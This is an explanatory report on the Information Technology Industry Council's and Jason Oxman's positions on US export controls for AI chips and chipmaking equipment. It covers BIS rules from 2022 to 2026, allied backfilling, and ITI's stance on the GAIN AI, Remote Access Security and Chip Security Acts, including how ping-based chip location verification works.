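# Jason Oxman and the Information Technology Industry Council on US export controls for AI chips

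## Who are Jason Oxman and ITI, and what do US chip export controls restrict?

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a Washington trade association, founded in 1916, that represents about 80 technology companies. Jason Oxman has been its president and chief executive since 2019. ITI lobbies Congress on export controls, among other subjects. Export controls are legal rules that forbid sending certain goods, software or technology abroad, or require a government licence to do so. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to the most capable chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and to the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on commercial technology and issues the licences.

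### Oxman, ITI and its members

Oxman has spent much of his career in senior roles at trade associations. When ITI hired him to succeed Dean Garfield, he had headed the Electronic Transactions Association, which represents payments companies, since 2012 (Bryant, 2019, *ITI chooses another tech association leader as CEO*). Before that he was a senior vice president at the Consumer Technology Association.

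ITI's members include Google, OpenAI and the chip designer Nvidia, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In testimony to a House subcommittee in April 2026, Oxman also named Intel and Microsoft, and cited the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as an example of members' investment. The AI developer Anthropic left in September 2026 because ITI opposed three chip bills. ITI uses the term "AI stack" for the technology these companies build together, in linked layers from chips and data centres up to models and applications.

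ITI's wide membership includes companies with different interests in chip sales. Nvidia earns money when a Chinese firm buys its chips, and TSMC earns money by fabricating chips for the companies that design them. Google and Microsoft fill data centres with chips and rent out the computing power. OpenAI needs that computing power for its own models and competes with Chinese developers who want the same hardware. Khawam (2026) points out in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that chipmakers profit from sales to China, while AI developers face Chinese rivals whom those sales would help. A limit on exports can therefore reduce one ITI member's revenue while holding back another member's competitor.

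In a footnote to a September letter to congressional leaders, ITI (2025) calls itself "a consensus-driven organization" and says the letter reflects its members' collective opinions "and not the position of any one company". It does not explain there how members reach a consensus or what happens when one objects. An ITI letter is therefore good evidence of what the association wants from Congress, but much weaker evidence of what Google or OpenAI thinks of a particular bill.

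Of the main documents, Oxman himself signed the letter of 8 September 2025, which objects to three chip bills by name, and gave the April 2026 testimony. Most of that testimony is about other things chip companies want, such as tax credits, faster permits, lower tariffs and a bigger electricity grid. A few paragraphs cover export controls, and in them Oxman asks for "targeted, risk-based frameworks" and a larger budget for BIS. ITI's staff have discussed the controls in more detail, most fully in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (2026), which Flynn, an ITI senior vice president, delivered to the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June 2026. Flynn also wrote a post on export controls for ITI's blog in April 2026.

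### How an export control works

BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, which describes each controlled item in technical terms and gives it a classification number. A company that wants to export a product first checks whether it is on the list and whether the list requires a licence for the destination country. If so, the company applies to BIS. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) explains that BIS then weighs the destination, the end user (who will receive the item) and the end use (what they will do with it).

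An item can also need a licence without being on the list. BIS maintains a separate Entity List of companies, institutions and people, including Huawei, whose activities it considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to supply them. Other rules depend on how an item will be used, so an otherwise unrestricted part needs a licence if it is going to a plant that makes advanced chips. Americans may also need a licence to help such a plant with goods that the United States does not control.

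Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Taiwan make the advanced ones. American law reaches those chips through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, BIS claims authority over certain goods made abroad if they are the direct product of US technology or software, or if they are made with equipment that is.

An applicant's chance of getting a licence depends largely on which policy BIS uses to review the application. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS will probably refuse, while under "case-by-case review" it could decide either way. When BIS moved one group of chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected companies to submit about 100 more licence applications a year.

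That change concerned Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips, and it makes a useful worked example. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets two technical ceilings. A chip must have a "total processing performance" below 21,000, a score that rises with the number of operations per second and with their numerical precision, and its memory bandwidth must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An exporter with a Chinese customer for such a chip must also certify, among other things, that:

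- the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, or divert factory capacity from chips for American users;
- total shipments of that chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before they leave.

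BIS and the other reviewing agencies then approve or refuse the application. If the exporter neither supplies the certification nor commits to supplying it before export, the presumption of denial applies.

### Why chips and chipmaking machines have separate controls

Semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME) is the machinery used to make chips, such as lithography, deposition and inspection tools. BIS imposed controls on chips and SME on the same day but as distinct areas, because a country that cannot buy advanced chips can try to make them. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the aim as restricting China's ability "to both purchase and manufacture" certain high-end chips.

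American companies also have a smaller share of the SME market than of the AI chip market. They dominate the design of AI chips, so a US rule on chips covers most of what a Chinese buyer would want. Oxman put the US share of the $133 billion SME market at about 41%, and Japanese and Dutch companies make much of the rest. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. American machines also contain foreign parts, such as mirrors and magnets. A US rule on SME therefore leaves Chinese buyers with foreign suppliers unless those suppliers' governments also restrict sales or US law applies to their products.

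### The controls from 2022 to 2026

BIS issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. It added certain high-performance chips, computers containing them, and several kinds of SME to the Commerce Control List. It also required a licence to supply any Chinese plant making logic chips (which calculate) at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or below, or flash storage with 128 layers or more. Applications to supply Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial, while those for plants owned by multinationals got case-by-case review. The United States imposed these controls unilaterally, without matching controls in other supplier countries. The controls also marked a change of aim. In a public briefing later that month, BIS (2022) said that the United States could no longer settle for a "relative" advantage in these technologies and should keep "as large of a lead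 as possible".

Nvidia responded by selling China slightly weaker chips that fell outside the rule. Allen and Goldston note that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 model on one of these, the H800. BIS judged that the weaker chips gave "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, so on 17 October 2023 it issued two further rules, one for SME and one for advanced computing, which brought many more chips and machines under control. BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC's Access* (2024) describes both as reinforcing the 2022 controls, and adds that parts for China's own SME also need a licence.

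The update of 2 December 2024 targeted suppliers to the chip industry. According to Allen and Goldston, BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign-made semiconductor manufacturing equipment containing any US-origin chip. They read this as covering effectively every chip in the world, since BIS counted chips made with American machines as US-origin.

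In January 2025 BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The new Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026.

In April 2025 the administration announced that it would ban sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall below the existing limits, but it reversed itself a few months later. On 8 December, according to JD Supra, President Trump said that Nvidia and AMD could sell China the much more powerful H200 and MI325X in return for a 25% fee to the US government. The January 2026 rule put that into effect. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued in the agency's announcement that sales "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Khawam calculates that the 50% cap would still let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-class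 chips, roughly twice as many as he says Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Sales did not begin immediately, because Beijing first told its large technology companies to pause their orders and strict American licence terms delayed shipments.

All of these rules left a gap. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, so a Chinese company could lawfully use chips in a foreign data centre that it could not have bought and shipped home. The law firm Wiley traces this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS narrowed the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, which it presented as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment (BIS, 2026). Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days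 to get a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The legality of earlier arrangements may well be disputed too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the agency's claims about it "contestable".

Morrison Foerster lists no changes to the January policy on H200-class chips. The following position for December 2026 is based on both the official texts and the law firm's account.

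| Transaction | Treatment in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200-class or weaker controlled AI chips, from the United States to users in China or Macau | Licence needed; case-by-case review if the exporter meets the January 2026 conditions |
| Stronger AI chips to China or Macau | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| AI chips to the foreign operations of companies with headquarters in China or Macau | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
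| AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Licence needed since November 2026, except for qualifying buyers with US headquarters |
| AI chips for a data centre anywhere that gives companies with headquarters in China or Macau more than 12 million units of total processing performance | Licence needed since November 2026 |
| SME for plants in China that make advanced chips | Licence needed; BIS set a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned plants in 2022 |

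The 12 million threshold is lower than it sounds. It equals about 570 chips at the January ceiling of 21,000 each.

### Why chip bills travel with the defence bill

Every measure in this history came from the executive branch, and BIS can reverse its own rules, as the H20 and H200 decisions showed. Congress would have to pass a statute to set limits that a president cannot lift alone. A separate bill on chips needs floor time in both chambers and the president's signature, and committee support does not guarantee either. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review chip sales to China, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 while David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was publicly criticising it.

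Members of Congress can get around this by using the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defence policy bill. Because it nearly always passes, they routinely attach measures that would have difficulty passing on their own. A president who dislikes a chip clause in the final text must accept it or veto the whole bill.

Congress has long used the NDAA to change export controls. After concern about technology reaching China, it used the NDAA for fiscal year 1999 to reclassify commercial satellites as defence articles, which moved control over their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its main powers, was part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019.

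A chip measure added this way can still be removed when the House and Senate negotiate the final text. In 2025 the Senate's version of the defence bill, the NDAA, included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Negotiators dropped it after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. For both supporters and opponents of a chip bill, much of their effort therefore goes into getting a clause into the defence bill or removing it, which is why ITI wrote to the leaders of both chambers in September 2025, while the NDAA was before the Senate.

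## Why does ITI want controls coordinated with allies, and does going alone hurt US firms?

ITI wants the United States to coordinate export controls with its allies because it expects foreign companies to take the sales that American companies give up. Most of its statements on this date from 2025 and 2026. Its reactions to the Commerce Department's rules are much harder to find.

### ITI's reactions to the Commerce rules

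Searches found no ITI statement or filing on the rules of October 2022, October 2023 or December 2024, or on the January 2026 rule that allowed case-by-case review of H200 sales. ITI may still have commented, since a web search could easily miss a filing in the government docket for the first rule, BIS-2022-0025. Such comments can influence later rules. BIS (2023) gave public comments as one basis for the new chip limits of October 2023, and then allowed 60 days for another round.

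The only reaction found from those years is a joint letter from December 2024, in which ITI and four other associations objected to controls on AI exports that the Biden administration was drafting. They urged the administration to "reconsider the path forward" and to work with industry (Software & Information Industry Association [SIIA], 2024). Five associations had to accept the same wording, so the letter is a weak guide to what ITI would have said alone.

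Searches found no ITI response to the November 2026 rule on remote access either, though the comment period is still open. The rule is directly relevant to ITI's case for working with other governments. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS warns that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

### How backfilling works

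ITI's argument against unilateral controls has four steps:

1. The United States forbids an American company to sell a product to a Chinese customer.
2. A company in another country sells the customer something similar. This is called backfilling.
3. China has what it wanted, so the control has done little for American security.
4. The American company has lost revenue that would have paid for research, and its foreign competitor has gained some.

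If every government whose companies make a product restricts it, no other supplier is left to make the sales that US firms give up. Flynn therefore asked the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 to pursue "plurilateral" controls, which a small group of supplier countries adopts together.

His main example was chipmaking equipment. He said companies in allied countries are allowed to sell China machines that their American competitors cannot, so the United States loses those sales. The machines include tools for deposition, inspection and deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the generation before extreme ultraviolet. Some of the buyers are on the US Entity List. Flynn added that China uses the DUV machines to make AI chips and gains know-how that helps it develop its own extreme ultraviolet machines.

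The gap extends to maintenance. The consultancy Capstone points out in *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* that chipmaking machines need frequent and complex servicing, and without it, the equipment China already has could wear down. The Biden administration pressed allies to restrict servicing as the United States does, but did not get full agreement.

If American companies have 41% of the equipment market, as Oxman says, foreign companies sell about $78 billion of equipment a year. How quickly they can replace blocked American sales depends on the tool. A Dutch or Japanese company that already makes an equivalent can take the order at once, but if only an American company makes the tool, the Chinese buyer has to wait for someone to develop a substitute.

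AI chips fit the argument less well, because American companies dominate their design and the foreign direct product rule covers the ones made in Taiwan. The company most likely to replace American suppliers is therefore Chinese, such as Huawei, and no agreement with the Netherlands or Japan would stop Huawei from selling to customers at home. Huawei is limited by the quality and number of its chips. McGuire (2025) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the best American AI chips were five times better than China's best and were produced in much greater quantity. If BIS blocks a shipment of Nvidia chips, China can probably replace only part of the computing power.

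The American company loses the sale whether or not an ally's company fills the order. If nobody fills it, the control has achieved its purpose, and Congress can weigh the lost revenue against a real reduction in what China can do. But if an ally's company does, the United States loses the same revenue while limiting China very little. This is why ITI's case for coordination is much stronger for equipment than for AI chips.

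### What a lost sale costs in research

In his April 2026 testimony, Oxman said that the US chip industry reinvests an average of 20% of its revenue in research and development. He and Flynn also said that about three-quarters of the industry's 2023 sales were outside the United States. Both figures come from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents chip companies.

Suppose a new control costs American companies $1 billion of chip sales to China. If no other buyer takes the chips, the companies would spend $200 million less on research at the 20% rate. If customers elsewhere buy half of the chips at the same price, the companies lose $500 million in sales and spend $100 million less on research. If those customers buy all of them at that price, the companies lose nothing. How much they could sell elsewhere depends partly on whether AI chips are in short supply, which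 is disputed. A chip designed for China, as the H20 was, may also be harder to sell in other countries.

The rate is only an average. A company can protect its research spending by accepting a lower profit for a year or two. It could cut research by more than 20 cents for each lost dollar if the Chinese orders were unusually profitable or it expected the market to stay closed permanently.

Oxman put the industry's 2025 revenue at $318 billion. If 20% of that went to research, the total would be about $64 billion, and the $200 million in the example would be roughly 0.3% of it. But a single rule can cost far more than $1 billion, and one company may bear most of the loss.

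The three-quarters figure is weak evidence about the effect of export controls on China, because it covers sales of every kind of chip to every foreign country. SIA (2024) put China's share of US chip sales at 35% in 2022, the year the controls began, but that share also includes ordinary chips for phones and cars. Congress would need an estimate of the sales that the controls have prevented, and neither Oxman nor Flynn offered one.

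Oxman said that American companies still have more than half of the world chip market. This does not prove that the controls did little harm, because the AI boom has raised demand for the companies' products and they might have sold even more without the controls. But it is hard to argue from these numbers that the controls have already crippled American research. R Street, a free-market think tank, is more critical. It argued in 2026 that the controls have hurt American companies and have not produced the results Congress wanted.

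### Could the United States have waited for its allies?

The Biden administration accepted that backfilling was a danger. Thea Kendler, BIS's assistant secretary for export administration, said in a speech at Stanford in November 2023 that the United States could not block American exports only for foreign companies to fill the gap. She also said coordinated controls work better over the long term. But BIS "could not wait" for other governments before it tightened the rules that October, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Could Not Wait' for Allies to Impose Similar Chip Controls* (2023).

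Her reasons were partly procedural. A multilateral control needs the agreement of every member of a formal regime, and Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main regime for technology with both civilian and military uses. Insisting on a multilateral control would therefore have given Russia a veto, and Kendler said that Russia had already hampered updates on emerging technologies. Many allies also had no legal power to restrict an item until one of these regimes had listed it, so even a plurilateral control required some of them to change their laws first.

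The United States introduced its controls in October 2022, and its two most important equipment-making allies announced theirs later, Japan in March 2023 and the Netherlands in June. In February 2023, before either announcement, the trade lawyer Clete Willems told a House committee that Dutch and Japanese companies had suggested the American rule would help their business in China, while US companies expected substantial harm. He saw "many positive elements" in the rule but said the administration should have coordinated its release better (WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*). The companies' views were expectations formed soon after the US announcement, not measured sales.

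Acting before its allies did exposed US firms to backfilling for months, which is consistent with ITI's argument. But it may also have helped persuade Japan and the Netherlands to adopt controls, since they were deciding whether to join an existing policy. Nobody can say when they would have acted if the United States had waited.

The allies' controls also did not match the American ones. In May 2024 an industry official from outside ITI complained that European governments told Washington and Beijing what each wanted to hear, then sold as much as they could. He said that Europe's trade figures for chipmaking equipment did not yet reflect efforts to limit sensitive sales, and that new US controls without allied support would "asymmetrically hurt American companies" (Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Continuing to 'Backfill' Items Under US Trade Controls on China* (2024)). Flynn still described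 the same gap two years later.

The Trump administration has said it wants to close the gap between American and allied controls. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House proposed encouraging allies to follow American controls "and not backfill", and using the foreign direct product rule if they did (Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls Creative Enforcement* (2025)). A year later, Trump's nominee to oversee export controls promised to work closely with allies (IANS's *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (2026)).

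ITI, the White House and many supporters of tighter controls all want allies to restrict equipment sales, but they disagree about what to do if an ally refuses. Flynn said that ITI looked forward to working with Congress and the administration on allied controls, but he proposed no deadline or penalty. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reports that ITI opposes the MATCH Act, a bill that would push allies to restrict these sales. An article in Just Security proposes an export control regime among a group of countries, like the one Western countries used against the Soviet Union. It suggests that the STRIDE Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026, could serve as a foundation.

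Allies have reasons to hold back besides lost sales. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns in *New Momentum, Old Problems* that China could retaliate. China has already restricted exports of critical minerals, and in April 2026 it strengthened its legal tools for responding to foreign controls. A Dutch or Japanese government that joins the United States therefore risks retaliation. ITI is right that a control works better when allies share it. But if "with allies" means "only once allies agree", the most reluctant of the important supplier countries decides what the United States can do. ITI has not explained how it would avoid that.

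### Did the controls cause China's drive for self-reliance?

ITI also argues that controls strengthen the Chinese companies that compete with its members. In ITI's September 2025 letter, Oxman wrote that China was tripling its chip production capacity, and called the surge in production and capability "a direct reaction to the U.S. export controls environment". If he is right, even controls that every ally adopts could backfire, because Chinese companies would eventually fill the gap.

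China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since the 1960s, long before the controls, according to the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China (USCBC, 2025). *U.S. Export Controls and China*, from the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, similarly says that Chinese policy already seeks self-reliance and restricts foreign companies' access to the market as Chinese ones become more capable. Oxman's own letter describes China's goal as "eliminating U.S. technology from its own information technology ecosystem". If that is China's goal, American companies would eventually have lost many of their Chinese customers whatever BIS did.

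USCBC makes the narrower, more defensible claim that controls have accelerated the campaign by removing Chinese chipmakers' American competitors. Chinese companies that would have preferred American chips now have to buy from Chinese manufacturers. USCBC adds that American manufacturers have also lost their view of what is happening in the Chinese market. Oxman similarly said in April 2026 that selling abroad teaches companies about their competitors and the state of the technology.

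As evidence of Chinese progress, Oxman cited a chip that Huawei released in 2023, made in China with a 7-nanometre-class process, and Huawei's search for AI chip customers in the Middle East and Southeast Asia. He also said that China planned to invest $142 billion in its chip industry, $67 billion more than the support in the American CHIPS and Science Act. That total does not show how much spending the controls added, because a government can also spend heavily on chips as part of a long-standing industrial policy.

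Supporters of the controls point out that China remains far behind. China spent $385 billion on imported semiconductors in 2024, according to McGuire, more than on any other import, including oil. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026) puts the US share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75% and China's at 15%, despite smuggling, and predicts that the gap will widen. In FDD Action's *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026), Craig Singleton and Ryan Fedasiuk argue that the United States and its allies still control the choke points for building advanced AI. Both organisations campaign for tighter controls, so their assessments should be read with the same caution as ITI's.

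China can be building chip factories faster because of the controls and still have much less computing power than if it could buy chips freely. The evidence fits the claim that the controls "accelerated" this building better than ITI's claim that it is a "direct reaction" to them. The policy question is whether the controls delay China in AI by more time than they save it in chipmaking, which depends on how long Chinese factories take to catch up. Neither ITI nor its opponents has measured this.

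### What ITI supports

ITI says it wants the government to run the existing controls better before adding to them. In the September 2025 letter, Oxman endorsed a proposed $122 million budget increase for BIS. Congress enacted $44 million, a little over a third of that. In 2026 he and Flynn supported a further proposed increase of $215 million, which was also in a House spending bill. Flynn described it as a 90% rise, which implies a previous BIS budget of about $240 million a year.

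Exporters have a commercial reason to want a larger BIS. Flynn told senators that the agency's workload had grown considerably and that licensing delays, or even the fear of them, could make foreign customers reconsider buying American products. More staff could also catch more smugglers, which supporters of tighter controls want. ITI has asked for closer cooperation between BIS and the intelligence agencies, and for Congress to write key BIS programmes into law.

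Flynn endorsed five bills to strengthen the agency:

- the BIS STRENGTH Act;
- the Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act;
- the BIS Licensing Efficiency Act;
- the Strengthening Export Controls Compliance Act;
- the Export Controls Enforcement Act.

All five bills had advanced in the House Foreign Affairs Committee by June 2026, but none had a Senate companion bill. They would not close the equipment gap by themselves, because the Dutch and Japanese governments decide what their companies may sell. A larger BIS could at most give American negotiators better evidence about what China is buying and from whom.

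ITI's other main request is help selling abroad. It supports the American AI Exports Program, a Commerce Department effort to promote exports of the whole AI stack, and wants Congress to make it permanent through the Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act. Flynn said the program would reduce other countries' use of Chinese AI. American companies are trying to win customers before a Chinese supplier does, which is the reverse of backfilling. New customers could also replace some of the revenue lost in China, and therefore some of the research money in the $1 billion example.

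Oxman valued the global AI market at $254.5 billion in April 2026, and Flynn valued it at $235 billion in June. Neither estimated how much of it the programme would win. Some of the sales will also need BIS's approval. Since November 2026, exporters have generally needed a licence to sell advanced American AI chips to Malaysian or Brazilian companies, so the speed of BIS's licensing now affects export promotion.

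## Why did ITI oppose the GAIN AI Act, the Remote Access Security Act and the Chip Security Act?

Oxman objected to the three bills because he expected each of them to make American technology harder to sell against Chinese competition. In a letter to the Republican and Democratic leaders of both chambers on 8 September 2025, he called the GAIN AI Act "overly broad" and asked Congress to refine the Remote Access Security Act. He wanted a study first on the Chip Security Act. ITI has kept arguing against that bill, in a blog post in March 2026 and in Flynn's Senate testimony that June.

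### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have required companies that wanted to sell advanced chips to China or another "country of concern" to certify first that customers in the United States had had the chance to buy them. By the time Oxman wrote, senators had included it in a package of amendments to their version of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026.

ITI's complaint was mostly about administration. Oxman wrote that the bill would complicate licensing, further strain BIS and burden American chip companies but not Chinese ones. He did not estimate how many applications it would affect. As a rough guide, BIS expected only about 100 more applications a year from the January 2026 rule on H200-class chips, which includes a similar certification. That sounds manageable, but BIS may need a long time to check a promise about a company's whole order book.

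Supporters said that chips were scarce and American buyers were waiting for them. Nvidia denied this in September 2025, saying that cloud providers could rent out every H100 and H200 they had online but that it could still fill new orders without delay. Both accounts could be true, because a start-up that rents computing power by the hour may find none available while Nvidia has chips in stock. A right to buy first would not help that start-up if it could not afford to buy the chips.

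Whether there was a shortage also affects how much the bill would have hurt chip companies. In a shortage, the seller could have found another buyer and would have lost little revenue. Without a shortage, few American customers would have used their right to buy first, and the main burden would have been paperwork and delay. ITI's argument holds only if the delay is long enough for the seller to lose the Chinese customer, and Oxman offered no evidence on that.

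At least one ITI member, Microsoft, disagreed with the association. The company, which buys chips in huge quantities, had publicly endorsed the GAIN AI Act by November 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal. Negotiators dropped the bill from the final NDAA the following month.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would address the gap in the controls on rented computing power by letting BIS control the use of an item through the internet or a cloud service, as it already controls shipment. BIS would still have to decide which items, users and purposes need a licence.

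ITI wanted Congress to make more of those decisions in the bill. Oxman warned that the bill could harm American companies' competitiveness and said that "at a minimum" it needed refining so that BIS could apply it effectively to the areas of real concern. He listed those areas as computing power, quantum information science and malicious cyber activity. He said an amendment by Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden made "some improvements" but asked for "greater specificity". So ITI was bargaining over the bill's scope and had not rejected it outright.

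Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act want to stop Chinese developers from renting chips that they cannot lawfully import, since a Chinese company can train a model on chips in a Malaysian data centre much as it could on chips in Shanghai.

ITI's argument that the bill would hurt American cloud companies is weaker because the bill could also affect their foreign competitors. A control on using American chips can apply wherever the chips are, so a foreign cloud company that runs on Nvidia hardware could face the same limits. American providers would then lose business mainly to data centres with Chinese chips, which are slower and harder to get. ITI's request for specificity is easier to defend. A cloud company with thousands of customers needs to know which of them it must investigate, and a vague rule could lead it to turn away harmless ones.

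The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. BIS's November rule on remote access sets a numerical threshold of computing power, the kind of precision ITI had asked for. A statute would still matter, because a later administration could withdraw the rule.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025 to make smuggling easier to detect. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Location verification is a technical or physical means of checking that an exported chip is where its seller said it would be. Licence holders would also have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip had moved, gone to a different user or been tampered with.

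In a second stage, Commerce would have a year to study additional measures, including "workload verification" (checking what a chip is being used to compute) and ways to change how a smuggled chip functions. If it judged any of these appropriate, it would have to make them compulsory within two years.

Congressman Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a softer version on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a supporter with no legal training, quotes the approved text and compares its deadlines with the original ones.

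| | Introduced, May 2025 | Approved by committee, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirements due | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Reliably verify whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, as far as practicable |
| Permitted means | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism that verifies location | On-site audits, attestations, timed signals or other means |
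| Study of further measures due | Within one year | Within two years |
| If Commerce finds a further measure appropriate | It must require it | It may require it |

The Commerce Department, not the exporter, would choose among the permitted methods. Rehman complains that the delays are far too long and that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand.

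The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would create enough work at BIS for ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That is small compared with the budget increases that ITI supports for the agency. The office also expects the bill's mandates on private companies to cost less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a large mandate. However, this figure excludes the main expense, which is what Nvidia or its customers would spend to verify where the chips are. Exporters of advanced chips already need a licence, and the budget rules do not count a new condition on a licence as a mandate.

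### How a timed signal can show where a chip is

The most contested method is "ping-based" verification, which relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It works in four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied.
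4. The server measures how long the round trip took and calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so a reply that takes two milliseconds has come from at most about 200 kilometres away. Suppose a company has a licence to send chips to Singapore, and a smuggler takes them to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could not get an answer from the chips over fibre in less than about 26 milliseconds. The smuggler can delay a reply, but that only makes the chips look further away.

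The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy document in favour of the bill, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 50 miles. That requires a server fairly close to the data centre. The group says that prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 and that companies could add the function through a software update, because modern AI chips can already prove their identity to a remote computer.

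A slow reply does not prove smuggling, because network congestion or a fault could also cause one. The committee's version therefore allows companies a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before they have to report a failure. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet, which would warn the seller that something was wrong but would not show where the chip had gone. Some legitimate data centres have no outside connection either, and would need audits or attestations. Smugglers who managed to copy a chip's secret key could have another computer answer from the approved site.

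A location check also does not reveal who is using the chip. A chip in an approved Malaysian data centre would pass even if a Chinese company was renting it, so the Chip Security Act does not replace controls on remote access.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relayed an MIT Technology Review interview, the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is second-hand, but it is consistent with Nvidia's statement,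 quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, that software location verification is "technically feasible to develop".

### How ITI's argument changed

ITI has argued less about whether location verification is feasible than about how customers would react to it. In the 2025 letter, ITI predicted that Chinese chipmakers would advertise their products as "tracking-free". Allied countries would then have to choose between a faster American chip and a Chinese one that they might consider more private. Oxman asked Congress to support the study of location verification that the White House had proposed in its AI Action Plan.

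By March 2026 ITI was objecting more to the government's role than to the technology. Flynn wrote a post the week before the House committee's vote, and the Indian technology magazine DQIndia reprinted it as *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. He accepted that companies could have "valid commercial reasons" to verify where chips are, but argued that a legal mandate would "create the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American AI and push customers towards other suppliers. He no longer asked for a study, and instead wanted Congress to give BIS more money and staff and to act against Chinese developers who copy American models by training on their outputs.

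Flynn also objected that the latest draft raised the possibility of workload verification, which is more intrusive than a location check. A bank or a foreign ministry might accept Nvidia knowing which city its chips are in but object if the US government could learn what they are computing.

In his June testimony, Flynn also told senators that Congress should not do BIS's job by setting the details of export controls in statute for years to come, because it cannot anticipate how the technology will develop. This argument is stronger against the original bill than against the committee's version, which lets Commerce choose the method and change it as technology improves. It is also in tension with ITI's request for "greater specificity" in the Remote Access Security Act, though ITI could reply that Congress should define the problem precisely and leave the technical solution to BIS.

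Flynn's distinction between voluntary and compulsory checks has some merit, since a customer may trust a supplier more than the supplier's government. But voluntary checks have a weakness as a defence against smuggling, because the buyers most likely to divert chips would be the least likely to agree to them, and a chip company gets paid wherever the chip ends up.

### The supporters' reply

Supporters of the Chip Security Act point first to smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) says the indictment added urgency to the bill, which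 a House committee approved a week later.

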